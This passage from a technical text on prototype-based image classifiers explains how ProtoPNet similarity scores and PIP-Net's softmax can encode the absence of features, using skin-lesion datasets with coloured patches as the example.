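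In ProtoPNet, the similarity score can encode an absence even if no backbone unit does. Suppose one number in each latent patch measures a wing stripe, and a prototype taken from a plain wing has a 0 there. A patch from another plain wing lies at a squared distance of 0.02 and scores 3.93. If that wing had a stripe that raised the number to 0.8, the squared distance would grow to 0.66 and the score would fall to 0.92. A match with this prototype therefore partly means "no stripe", even though the prototype's weight is positive and the explanation lists the match as a part the model found.

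PIP-Net can also encode absences through the softmax that makes all prototypes compete at each patch. Hesse and colleagues note that such normalisation can let one feature suppress another without a negative weight. Suppose only two prototypes compete, with values of 3 and 0 before the softmax. The first gets 95 per cent of the patch. If the second prototype's pattern also appears there and its value rises to 3, the first prototype's share falls to 50 per cent. Nauta and colleagues rejected a different normalisation because it would have made presence scores depend on each other. The softmax reintroduces some of this dependence within each patch, although a prototype can still score highly if it appears clearly elsewhere in the image.

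An experiment with PIP-Net gives some evidence that such effects are not always strong. After Nauta and colleagues switched off the network's prototypes for coloured patches, it recognised malignant lesions with inserted patches almost as well as those without. Switching off these prototypes would not have restored so much accuracy if the patches had also strongly suppressed the prototypes for malignant lesions.

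But learning from the absence of a patch would have helped PIP-Net less. Only about half of the benign photographs in its training data contained a patch, so by the Bayesian calculation a missing one could at most double the odds that a lesion was malignant. In the training data of Hesse and colleagues, every benign photograph had a patch, so a missing one made malignancy certain. The PIP-Net result also concerns only one feature, which was already known. Pasting each prototype's least activating image patches into photographs that match it well would test whether the network uses the absence of features that nobody has thought of.
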